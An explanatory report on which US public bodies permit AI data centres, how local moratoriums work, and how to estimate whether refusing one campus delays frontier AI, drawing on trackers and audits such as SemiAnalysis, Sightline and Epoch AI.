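# Do local data-centre permits change the pace of frontier AI?

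## Which permits an AI data centre needs and who grants them

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. The companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems at a given time) need very large ones, because training, testing and running those systems takes a great deal of computing power (compute). In the United States, a company needs permission from several public bodies to build such a campus. Residents often ask those bodies to refuse, mostly because of concerns about electricity bills, water, noise and diesel fumes. A separate question is whether a county's refusal of a data centre delays frontier AI.

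Towns and counties make only some of the permit decisions for an AI data centre, although press reports tend to call all of them local. State agencies, state utility commissions, regional grid operators and two federal agencies make or shape the rest.

### What the data centres are for

Frontier developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Experiments are the many smaller runs that test ideas before a company commits to a large one. Inference is running the finished model each time a user sends a request. A single site can handle all three, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permit filings.

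Many data centres do no training and no experiments. Some only serve AI models to users (inference), and many hold websites, company records and other ordinary computing unrelated to frontier AI. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* forecasts that by 2030 inference will make up more than half of all AI compute and 30 to 40% of total data-centre demand. Refusing a permit for one of these buildings might cost a company revenue, but it would not directly take compute away from the next model. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind a data centre is. Epoch AI says in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that even after a site is finished, it often does not know for sure who is using the compute, so a county board with only an application can hardly be certain either.

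The size of an AI data centre is usually measured by its electric power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is enough for around a million American homes. Some published figures give IT power, which counts only the computing hardware, while others give whole-site power, which includes cooling and other overhead and is 20 to 50% higher. At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW for the whole sites. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW of IT power. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle. Epoch AI makes these estimates from outside the companies, and reckons that about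 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### One campus, from farmland to chips

Related Digital is developing a campus for Oracle and OpenAI on 575 acres of farmland in Saline Township, Michigan, south of Ann Arbor. The campus will draw 1.4 GW from the local utility, DTE Energy. A developer can buy land without a public body's consent, but usually needs consent to use it for a data centre. The developer has to win a rezoning or a special-use approval from the town or county, normally after a public hearing. No vote is needed if the zoning code already lists data centres as a use permitted "by right".

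The Saline board, the only body involved that township residents elect, voted against the rezoning in September 2025. The landowners and Related Digital sued, and the board settled the following month, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. Under the settlement, the township zoned the land industrial and accepted the developer's site plan in return for limits on water-intensive cooling and a ban on later expansion, according to The Sun Times News (2026). Related Digital also pledged $10 million to the township and a fund for decommissioning. The settlement also obliged the township to approve a certificate carrying a tax abatement, which it did in July 2026 over residents' objections, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

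This stage has no standard length. In Gilroy, California, the city took years to approve an Amazon data centre. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't moves to suppress pushback on data centers* reports that the comment period closed two years before construction began, and that many residents had not known construction was coming.

A state agency, the Michigan Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy (EGLE), handled the air and wetland permits at Saline. Related Digital asked on 24 September 2025 for a waiver to start installing backup generators before it had an air permit. EGLE granted the waiver on 17 October, the air permit on 13 January 2026 and a permit to destroy about 9 acres of wetland on 16 January. Residents spoke at a hearing in December, mainly about the Saline River. Such a hearing can change a permit's conditions, but EGLE judges applications against pollution and wetland rules,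 so opposition to data centres in general gives it little ground to refuse one.

DTE needed the Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, to approve its contracts to supply the campus. By the morning of the vote, the case had drawn more than 5,500 comments, many asking for a contested case, a proceeding in which outside groups can file testimony. The commission approved the contracts on 18 December 2025 without holding a contested case (Planet Detroit, 2025). ELPC, an environmental law group, complained in its press release *Michigan Regulators Conditionally Approve DTE’s Saline Township Data Center Power Plan* that the staff's reading of an unredacted file had replaced public review. The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, said the contracts would leave DTE's other customers better off, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data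 Center* (2025). DTE itself was unlikely to refuse to supply the campus. Its spokesman told Planet Detroit that it has to serve any customer that comes into its territory, including data centres.

Michigan's attorney general has since challenged the contracts in the state Court of Appeals, but construction went ahead. Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the companies said major work was well under way and on schedule. ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* gives a completion target of the fourth quarter of 2027. This timeline is in line with Epoch AI's finding that the campuses it tracked in late 2025 take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of whole-site power. Local inspectors check the buildings against the code during construction, but residents have no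 vote.

Installing the chips comes last and is quick by comparison. In its buildout-speed data, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. There is no hearing on which chips go in or what they will compute.

At Saline, about four months passed between the township's refusal and the last of these state permits, and construction will take far longer. This permit timeline doesn't apply to every campus, because regulators can take much longer to approve a site that generates its own power or is on a crowded part of the grid.

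### Air permits and on-site power

Saline's air permit came quickly in part because the campus needs few generators. They will emit about 35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, below the 250-ton threshold for a "major" source. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government sets national limits and the states run permitting programs that must meet them, as the lawyer Amanda Garcia explains in Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026). A county or regional air office sometimes handles the permitting for the state.

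Sources above the threshold face a stricter review, which includes computer modelling of the local air and a requirement to fit the best available pollution controls. Air permitting in general takes from a few months to over a year, according to *Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, a page by the consultancy SCS Engineers. The law gives regulators one year to decide on a major permit once the application is complete, but they can miss that deadline. A memo by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) describes a Californian gas plant that waited more than three years and finally went to court for a decision. Developers therefore have good reason to stay below the threshold, which a site can do by accepting an enforceable cap on its emissions, even if its machines could emit more at full output. Lawyers call such a site a "synthetic minor" source, as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches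 Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains.

When a campus generates its own electricity, usually with gas turbines, to avoid waiting for the grid, utility regulators have less say over the project and whoever issues the air permit has more. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned this way, with gas on site first and a grid connection later.

The EPA has spent 2026 trying to make that permit less of an obstacle:

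- In May it proposed to let companies put up building shells and certain foundations before they have an air permit, according to National Law Review's *What’s New in New Source Review?* (2026). The existing rule bars much of this work, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) describes.
- It is considering whether some truck-mounted turbines could count as mobile sources, which would spare them the stricter reviews, Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources* reports.
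- Over the summer it proposed to drop the federal requirement that states give public notice of minor-source permits and take comments on them, for which the period is now 30 days.

Garcia objects that many "minor" sources are large industrial plants operating under an emissions cap. The EPA told Marketplace that states would remain free to choose their own process. Both are right based on the text, so in practice a resident's chance to comment would depend on the state.

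### Connecting to the grid

Interconnection is the approval and equipment needed to connect a large power user to the grid. The local utility handles the request. If the new load would strain the high-voltage network, the regional grid operator, which runs transmission across one large state or several states, must also study it. These studies can take years, and a law-firm briefing, Willkie (2026), describes multi-year backlogs.

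The federal government's role is limited but growing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and the connection of power plants to it, while the states control retail sales, according to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A data centre that buys from its utility is a retail customer. FERC had never claimed authority over connecting such customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. On 18 June 2026 it moved closer to doing so by issuing six orders, which White & Case say told the regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or change them. FERC still left retail service, siting and rates to the states, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

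In October FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the largest of these operators, to cut power at times to large users that had not brought matching new generation. It did so partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants together in one year (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM says this should be twice as fast as the present process, which implies that the process now takes about two years. PJM does not expect to take the first requests under the new system until late November 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*).

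Residents have less influence over this step than over any other public decision on the list. Anyone may comment on a FERC filing, but the filing covers engineering studies and who pays for new lines, and nobody votes on a particular site.

### What a moratorium does

A moratorium is a temporary legal pause on some kind of development while a government studies it and writes permanent rules. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of the law in all fifty states, distinguishes two legal forms. A council can pass an interim zoning ordinance, which temporarily removes data centres from the list of permitted uses and requires the same notice and hearings as any zoning change. Or it can suspend data-centre development under its general power to protect health and safety. This takes less procedure, but a court may strike the measure down if it decides the council was really regulating land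 use.

In either form, the pause usually stops officials from accepting or approving new applications. DeKalb County, Georgia's 2025 moratorium covered rezonings, building permits and even certificates of occupancy, but expressly let existing data centres continue, as Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* shows. Projects that already hold approvals normally survive too, often because state law on vested rights protects developers who have spent money in reliance on a permit. The moratorium itself may not explicitly exempt them. Of 348 texts that Bommarito analysed, covering wind, solar and battery projects as well as data centres, 77% contain no exemptions. The reach of vested rights is now in dispute in North Carolina, where a developer is suing to keep Chatham County's moratorium from blocking a 750 MW project on which it says it spent more than $11 million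 in reliance on a county zoning permit, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

A town's moratorium has no hold over state permits, utility contracts or land in the next county. (The statewide pauses of 2026 work differently, in New York through state environmental permits and in Texas through grid connections.)

State law also limits how local governments can adopt a moratorium and how long it can last. The local government generally has to find that it needs time to study the matter, name a valid public purpose, apply the pause evenly and set an end date, often within a year. California allows 45 days at first and extensions to two years in total, but only where officials can show a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. Courts expect the government to carry out the study it promised. In 2002 the US Supreme Court let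 a 32-month pause at Lake Tahoe stand, relying partly on evidence that the planning agency had worked diligently throughout.

Some local governments cannot impose a moratorium. Hill County, Texas, adopted one and rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning power. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that preempts, or overrides, local rules on data centres. Pennsylvania bars local moratoriums, but according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), it now requires the local government's consent to a project before issuing state permits. Virginia's bar on moratoriums matters most because it applies to Loudoun County, which Bommarito calls the largest data-centre market in the world. Loudoun concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket pause, so it ended by-right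 approval instead, and each new data centre must now apply for a special exception.

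## How to define the effect of one permit decision

The counterfactual effect of refusing a permit is the difference between the date when the most capable AI systems reach a given level of ability after the refusal and the date when they would have reached it after an approval. Researchers can observe only one of these dates, so they have to estimate the difference by tracing the steps that lead from a local vote to slower work at an AI company.

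A refusal slows frontier AI only if the project would otherwise have opened on time and nobody builds the same capacity at another site. The missing capacity also has to be a noticeable part of what the industry adds in a year, and AI developers have to get less done without it. These conditions fit into a short formula:

Days of delay = 365 × G × p × (1 − d) ÷ A × e

- G is the project's capacity in gigawatts.
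- p is the probability that the decision, and not a lack of finance, equipment or power, kept the project from opening on time.
- d is displacement, the share of the blocked capacity that someone builds at another site within the period studied.
- A is the number of gigawatts that the group under study adds in a year. The group can be the whole industry or one company.
- e is the number of days that frontier progress slips for each day that compute slips.

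If the industry adds A gigawatts a year, it adds A ÷ 365 gigawatts a day, so a shortfall of G gigawatts puts it 365 × G ÷ A days behind. The formula's other terms adjust this delay for the chance that the refusal made no difference, for replacement sites, and for how much AI progress depends on compute.

Governments use similar arithmetic to judge their spending. The *Additionality Guide*, a British manual for appraising regeneration schemes, corrects a scheme's gross effect for displacement and for "deadweight", meaning what would have happened anyway.

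### What each term has to capture

G and A have to use the same measure, either IT power or whole-site power. A is also less certain than it looks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction, expects the world to add about 50 GW in 2027 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026, *Datacenters 2027*). The same report cites a forecast of only about 25 GW from the investor Brad Gerstner. One gigawatt is about 7 days of growth on the first forecast and 15 on the second, before adjusting for p, d and e.

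p is hard to determine because projects run late for many reasons at once. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius. Its developer planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months but took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical systems took far longer to install than the shell. If the town had spent three extra months on a final permit while the chillers were still missing, the campus would have opened no later. Similarly, if two public bodies would both refuse a project, neither refusal changes the outcome if the other stands, although together they stop the project.

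Displacement includes more than a developer moving its project to the next county. Makers of large electrical equipment have queues three to four years long, and Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that when one buyer drops out, the next in line takes the slot. The industry then gets its capacity even if the original developer gives up, but that developer still loses it. So d depends on whose progress is being measured, and it has to cover the same group as A.

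The effect of a permit decision also depends on the period over which it is measured. Hardly any computing capacity can move to another site within three months, because a large campus takes years to build and there is little finished space to rent in the meantime. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* cites a vacancy rate of 1%, from the property firm JLL. Much more capacity can move over three or four years.

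The last term, e, is about AI research and has little to do with land or power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. This implies that if compute reaches every level a month late, ability does too, so e equals one. But the model depends on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. If researchers can keep finding improvements at nearly the same pace with less compute, e is below one.

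The value of e is also lower for a site that only serves users, unless losing the site forces the company to move chips from research to serving customers.

### Why the formula works only for small changes

The formula treats p, d, A and e as fixed numbers. This is reasonable when a single county refuses a single campus, because the refusal leaves thousands of other sites and all other projects unchanged. It is no longer reasonable when refusals cover a large part of the market. Developers then compete for the remaining sites, the good ones run out, and d falls. Meanwhile, e probably rises as the compute shortage grows, because developers can drop their least promising experiments first but eventually have to drop ones they needed.

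The value of A also has to come from the year in which the capacity is missing. The industry's yearly additions are growing, so a missing gigawatt causes fewer days of delay in 2027 than it would have in 2024.

A delay and a cancellation need different treatment. If a hearing delays a campus by six months, the industry lacks that campus's capacity for six months, and the formula gives the resulting lag. Most of the lag disappears once the campus opens, though developers may still be somewhat behind because of the experiments they could not run in the meantime. After a cancellation, the industry lacks the capacity until somebody builds a replacement. A cancellation is in practice a delay of unknown length, and how much of the replacement is included in d depends on the period chosen.

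The formula also leaves out an upper limit on the effect of a delay. A campus that opens 90 days late cannot by itself put a developer's compute more than 90 days behind schedule, even if the formula gives a larger number because the campus is big and the developer's A is small.

The distinction between cancellation and delay matters because they tend to happen to different kinds of project. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that opposition often kills proposals that exist only on paper. It rarely kills a large, well-funded project, but it adds months to permits, hearings and rights-of-way. Together, these delays can exceed a year. They now expect Oracle's contested campus in New Mexico to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle had promised delivery in the first half of 2027.

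### Which term each public argument is about

People who argue about data-centre permits often seem to contradict one another when they are making claims about different terms.

The most common claim is that d is high. In an April 2026 opinion piece quoted by the Carolina Journal, the North Carolina legislators David Willis and Jeff McNeely wrote that if the state does not build this infrastructure, "it gets built somewhere else", perhaps in Virginia or overseas. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, gives an economic argument for this claim. Demand for computing remains after a permit is refused, and a company racing to deploy it may lose more by waiting years for a grid connection than by paying extra to generate its own power. Such a company will take a worse site rather than go without one. Large operators also hold land in several places for this reason, so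 some have a second site ready.

This is a good argument that most serious projects reappear, but a weaker one about when they do. A campus that opens in Virginia two years late has gone "somewhere else", but its compute was unavailable during the delay. Depp also stresses that power, transmission and transformers are in short supply nationwide. If so, a project that moves may take power or equipment that another data centre would have used, in which case the industry as a whole recovers less than the developer does.

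Some opponents of moratoriums assume the reverse. R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026) calls New York's one-year pause a setback for the whole country. If that means a setback to the country's AI capacity, it requires a low d, because projects that moved to Ohio would be a large loss for New York but a very small one for the country. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* says government control over data centres is largely an illusion, since "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will". Both organisations are critical of such restrictions, but their arguments conflict, because a New York pause can't seriously reduce national compute if other states build the data centres instead.

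Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, write that "pausing data centers is pausing AI". This claim assumes a low d and an e near one. They are arguing against a bill in Congress, announced in March 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, that would halt construction nationwide. A low d is plausible for a national ban, because a developer would have no other American county to go to, and moving abroad is slower and raises other questions. This reasoning does not apply to one county's refusal, which leaves the rest of the country open.

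Their high e is disputable even for a national ban. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing data centres would keep running while companies spent their money on better research using the compute they have and on power supplies for when building resumes. It concludes that a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only months. The essay gives no calculation for this, but the mechanism is sound and makes e less than one.

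Another claim is that p is low because the blocked projects were never going to open on time. There is strong evidence of a glut of speculative proposals. Depp reports that requests to connect about 1,800 projects to the Texas grid total 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and that only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. Knuhtsen and colleagues count a project as serious if it has at least two of secured land, a defined source of power, and approved permits. Most projects that local opposition stops do not meet that standard. A later SemiAnalysis audit, described in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, finds that moratoriums tend not to apply to a project's site, permit or timeline, so only about 2.3 of the 21 GW in affected areas is likely to be late.

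One weakness of this argument is that permits are among the things that make a project serious. A proposal that loses its rezoning vote stays at the early stage partly because it lost, and an analyst who sorts projects by stage may then conclude that the refusal hardly mattered. Financing and equipment orders often wait for permits too. A project's stage on the day of the refusal is therefore an imperfect guide to p, though this doesn't imply that most paper projects were real.

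Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in North Carolina, gives another reason to expect a low p. He told the Carolina Journal that local moratoriums would have little practical effect because few places have the power, transmission, water and land that a data centre needs, and many of the towns that adopted one would never have received a viable proposal. If suitable sites are that scarce, d is also affected, because a refusal by a county with a suitable site is harder to make up for elsewhere. Sanders expects a moratorium in such a place to delay a project or push it to a neighbouring area.

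Unlike these sceptics, Axios calls local opposition the one thing that could slow the AI boom. That would require p to be high and d to be low for a large amount of capacity. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) criticises moratoriums from the left as a "tempting shortcut", but it argues that people should want democratic oversight of AI, and that argument would hold even if the delay turned out to be long.

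### Two opposite errors about displacement

Setting d to zero is the easier mistake, because it only takes adding up the gigawatts that local bodies have refused and calling the total lost. If a developer loses a vote in one county, loses again in the next, and wins in a third, the tally shows two blocked campuses even though the campus is running. Developers do move in this way. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi.

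The opposite error is to set d to exactly one, which implies that a refusal has no effect. The US Bureau of Land Management made this error when it approved four coal leases in Wyoming. It concluded that national carbon emissions would be no higher than if it had refused, reasoning that other mines would have supplied the coal anyway. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this unlawful in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017). E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* reports that the judges called the assumption of perfect substitution irrational and contrary to basic principles of supply and demand. Removing a large source of supply normally raises the price, and at a higher price buyers use less.

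The economics is similar for data centres. A developer usually picks its preferred site first, so the replacement tends to be more expensive, slower or smaller, and some marginal projects never find one. If d were one for every refusal, every county in the country could refuse every data centre without slowing construction. A d of 0.9 is quite different from a d of one, because each refusal then removes a tenth of the project's capacity, and these losses add up over many refusals.

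### One decision and all decisions together

Suppose a developer wants to build one campus and ten counties have equally good sites. If one county refuses but the other nine would approve, the developer goes to another county and loses almost nothing, so each county's marginal effect is close to zero. But if all ten refuse, the campus isn't built. The combined effect of the refusals is larger than the sum of the marginal effects because each marginal effect assumes that the other counties would approve.

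Willis and McNeely think a refusal is pointless because the project will go elsewhere. The AI Now Institute makes the same observation about displacement, but calls it a collective action problem and argues for a national moratorium, which would leave the project nowhere else to go in the country. Both positions are consistent with a high d for one county and a much lower d for the nation.

The fall in d would probably be gradual. A consultant quoted by Sunnucks in *Data center diaspora* expects developers to turn to friendlier states, federal land and campuses with their own power before other countries. Refusals therefore do the industry little harm at first, but more as the better alternatives fill up. Sunnucks also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay as many as 45% of planned US data centres. Many planned projects will never be built, so the share of real capacity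 at risk may be quite different. But a formula for marginal decisions no longer applies at anything near that scale.

Besides using up alternatives, a refusal can change what other places do, and the marginal effect excludes this by definition. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers increasingly withdraw proposals before the vote to avoid a public rejection that opponents in other counties could cite. If one county's refusal persuades three more to refuse, its full effect is larger than the formula gives. That influence is hard to measure because the other three might have refused anyway.

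### When one campus serves one leading company

Dividing by the whole industry's A spreads the loss of a campus over every company in the world, which is misleading if the campus would have hosted most of one frontier developer's training. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues credit three sites, in Abilene, Indiana and Georgia, with producing models such as GPT-6 and Fable 5.5. Refusing one of these sites at the right moment would have affected frontier AI more than refusing an average data centre of the same size.

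For such a case, A should be the capacity that the company adds in a year. A gigawatt is a week's growth for an industry that adds 50 GW a year, but half a year's growth for a developer that adds 2 GW. The company's d may also differ. The company can rent from other operators, or move its customers' requests to other sites and keep the best machines for training, but it doesn't benefit when a rival takes its place in the equipment queue.

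The average effect of many permit refusals is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. If 99 refusals out of 100 change nothing and the other delays the leading developer by 100 days, the average delay is one day, even though no refusal caused a one-day delay.

Even then, delaying one company does not necessarily delay the frontier, which is set by whichever developer has the most capable system. If a rival would have released an equally capable model three weeks after the company's original date, the frontier is delayed by at most three weeks, however long the company's own delay lasts.

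## Counts of blocked projects and audits of the construction pipeline

Most published figures on local opposition are evidence about p, the probability that a public decision, rather than some other problem, kept a project from opening on time. Some come from trackers, which count either the projects that met opposition or the moratoriums that governments adopted. Others come from auditors, who start from a list of data centres under development and assess which will open late and why. During 2026 the trackers' counts grew severalfold, while the most detailed audit found that moratoriums outside Texas were likely to delay only three projects.

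### What the trackers count

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, counts the projects that opponents have blocked or delayed and adds up the investment their developers had announced. It counted 20 projects worth nearly $100 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and 75 worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The average announced investment per project therefore fell from about $5 billion to $1.7 billion. Opposition seems to have spread from a few giant campuses to many ordinary ones, though the same pattern would appear if the tracker had become better at finding small cases.

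Bommarito counts legal measures instead of projects. The April 2026 edition of his dataset lists 222 measures in 30 states. Because these include measures against solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining, the total is higher than the number of data-centre moratoriums, and reporters can easily confuse the two. Of the 222 measures, 148 were in force, 24 were pending or proposed, and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. Bommarito used AI research agents to collect about 4,400 documents, and he publishes the whole inventory as a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

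A later edition of the list, which Axios charted on 31 October 2026, shows 173 new data-centre moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025.

The newsletter Interconnected keeps a third count, on a dashboard that covers only data centres. The number of active moratoriums rose from 55 in April 2026 to 183 in August, according to its *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*. Nearly all of these are temporary. When *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* introduced the dashboard, most active moratoriums were one-year pauses and only three were permanent bans.

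These lists disagree on how many measures are in force. In April, Bommarito counted 148 and Interconnected counted 55, which is unsurprising because Bommarito includes energy projects. But 183 active moratoriums in August is hard to reconcile with 173 new ones in June, because most pauses last about a year. Either Interconnected misses many small towns or Bommarito uses a broader definition. Tom's Hardware put the total at more than 300 in October. All the trackers show a steep rise in 2026, which is probably enough for following the politics.

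### Why the counts do not measure delay

An announced investment usually covers a whole campus, which the developer may build in phases over many years. Cloudburst's campus in San Marcos, Texas, is a 1.2 GW project worth more than $10 billion, but the developer promised only 50 MW of it for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that all 1.2 GW would open that year. Data Center Watch's headline figure adds the announced investment in delayed projects to that in blocked ones, so if a hearing delayed the first building by a month, the figure would include the full $10 billion.

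Dollar totals are also a poor measure of computing capacity, because some announcements include the chips and others only the buildings. The campus at Saline Township, Michigan, costs about $16 billion for 1.4 GW. At that price, the $130 billion total would buy about 11 GW, or 30% of what SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027. Counting all of that as lost capacity would imply that three months of local opposition had prevented more than three months' worth of construction, but it would also assume that every project was real.

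Counting ordinances has a different weakness, because it gives a rural county the same weight as Loudoun County, Virginia. Knuhtsen and colleagues looked at four Indiana counties that had adopted moratoriums by April 2026 (Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White). None had a data centre, and SemiAnalysis's forecast contained nothing there beyond early-stage proposals. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, which the governor vetoed in April, but developers had less than 5 MW planned in the state.

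Other moratoriums stop real but small projects. *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, published by the cooling-equipment company Iceotope, describes two. In Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, a moratorium stopped a proposal of 54,000 square feet, about the size of a large supermarket. In North Tonawanda, New York, the council blocked the conversion of an 80,000-square-foot cryptocurrency site to AI by extending its moratorium. Each adds one to the count, the same as a moratorium that stopped a gigawatt campus would.

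Some analysts count gigawatts in places where a pause applies or might apply. This is better than counting ordinances, but it measures the capacity exposed to a pause, which can be many times larger than the capacity delayed. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk of delay* (Walton, 2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF. After the November elections, Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counted 158.6 GW of planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. More than half of that is in Texas, where the consultancy Rystad Energy expects a renewed freeze lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 GW.

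The counts can also be too low. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, companies often drop a site without any public record. Counts also miss developers that never apply because a neighbouring county has just voted no. Nobody knows how many such cases there are.

### Sightline's forecast and the argument over the denominator

The claim that half of the data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled comes from Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy and data-centre projects. Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that Sightline expected 30 to 50% of the year's planned AI data centres to be delayed or cancelled. Sightline had found 140 projects, totalling at least 16 GW, due to open by the end of the year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Since a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, most of the rest could not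 open in time.

Sightline had a precedent for expecting widespread delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late. Cancellations were much rarer, with nine in Sightline's whole database at that point. Many headlines nevertheless shortened "delayed or cancelled" to "cancelled".

Sightline's forecast is weak evidence about local permits even if it is accurate. The main causes Sightline gives are shortages of electrical equipment and power. It also expected the growing number of moratorium proposals to raise the risk of delays and cancellations, but for later projects. The 30 to 50% forecast would have been much the same if no town had adopted a moratorium.

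Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the total on which the forecast's percentage is based. The version of Sightline's figures they cite has about 12 GW due in the United States in 2026, with the same 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis, which checks construction with satellite images, estimates that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves, excluding projects by outside developers. Knuhtsen and colleagues infer that Sightline mainly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed.

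They also argue that nearly all the capacity Sightline flagged was never going to open in 2026. One example is Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas that was supposed to open its first 300 MW that year. Its developer's website offers little beyond a contact button, and satellite images show no work at the site. Another is a 400 MW Texas campus that APR Energy announced in June 2025 and planned to open in early 2026, though it was still looking for a developer, a customer and partners. SemiAnalysis leaves projects like these out of its near-term forecast, so their failure does not change it. Over six months, its forecast for the capacity that large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved by about 1%, and its forecast for rented data centres by less than 5%.

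Other evidence supports SemiAnalysis on the construction figures. Sims reports that Sightline had just over 25 GW scheduled for 2027, with less than 10 GW being built. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that by November about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the top 20 states, or roughly 25 GW, was under construction. That figure is also from SemiAnalysis and is several months newer, so part of the gap is construction that started in between. But Sightline's total for announced projects is also lower than SemiAnalysis's forecast of what will actually open, which would be strange if Sightline's list were complete.

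Sightline may be roughly right about the share of announcements that fail. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. It also quotes a Bloomberg columnist's figure that first-time developers are behind almost half of the US pipeline. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) compares more than 200 GW of announcements worldwide with its own estimate of just over 100 GW added in five years.

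The two firms are partly answering different questions. Sightline estimates how many announced projects will meet their promised dates, while SemiAnalysis estimates how much capacity will be available compared with what a well-informed buyer already expected. The second question is more relevant to frontier AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic plan their training around data centres they have contracted for, and they lose no capacity when an unknown developer's announced project fails.

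Knuhtsen and colleagues are less convincing when they treat their forecast's stability as proof, since a stable forecast can still be wrong. They also say they "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but they wrote this in June, and their number matched the company's own guidance, not an observed result.

### SemiAnalysis's audit of the moratoriums

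In September 2026, SemiAnalysis looked specifically at moratoriums. Its analyst Maya Barkin took the projects inside areas with local restrictions, which came to about 20 GW, and checked them one at a time. A moratorium changes a project's opening date only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It covers the site. A county's pause, for example, often does not apply inside a city.
- It stops an approval that the project still needs.
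- It is still in force when the developer would otherwise have received that approval.

The last condition excludes more projects than one might expect. Most moratoriums last 6 to 12 months, according to Bommarito, while Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. If a county pauses building permits for one year, and a developer there will spend the next 18 months arranging power and finance before it needs one, the pause will end before the developer applies. The pause could still delay the project if the county stops reviewing applications and then has to work through a backlog, or if lenders wait until the new rules are known.

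Only about 1.5 of the 20 GW met all the conditions. Barkin and colleagues explain that most of the exposed capacity was either already protected or did not need the affected approval until after the pause. New York's statewide pause added 0.8 GW, which gives the totals Tom's Hardware published in October: of 21 GW, 2.3 GW was likely to be late, all of it in three projects. The count leaves out the state permit freeze in Texas.

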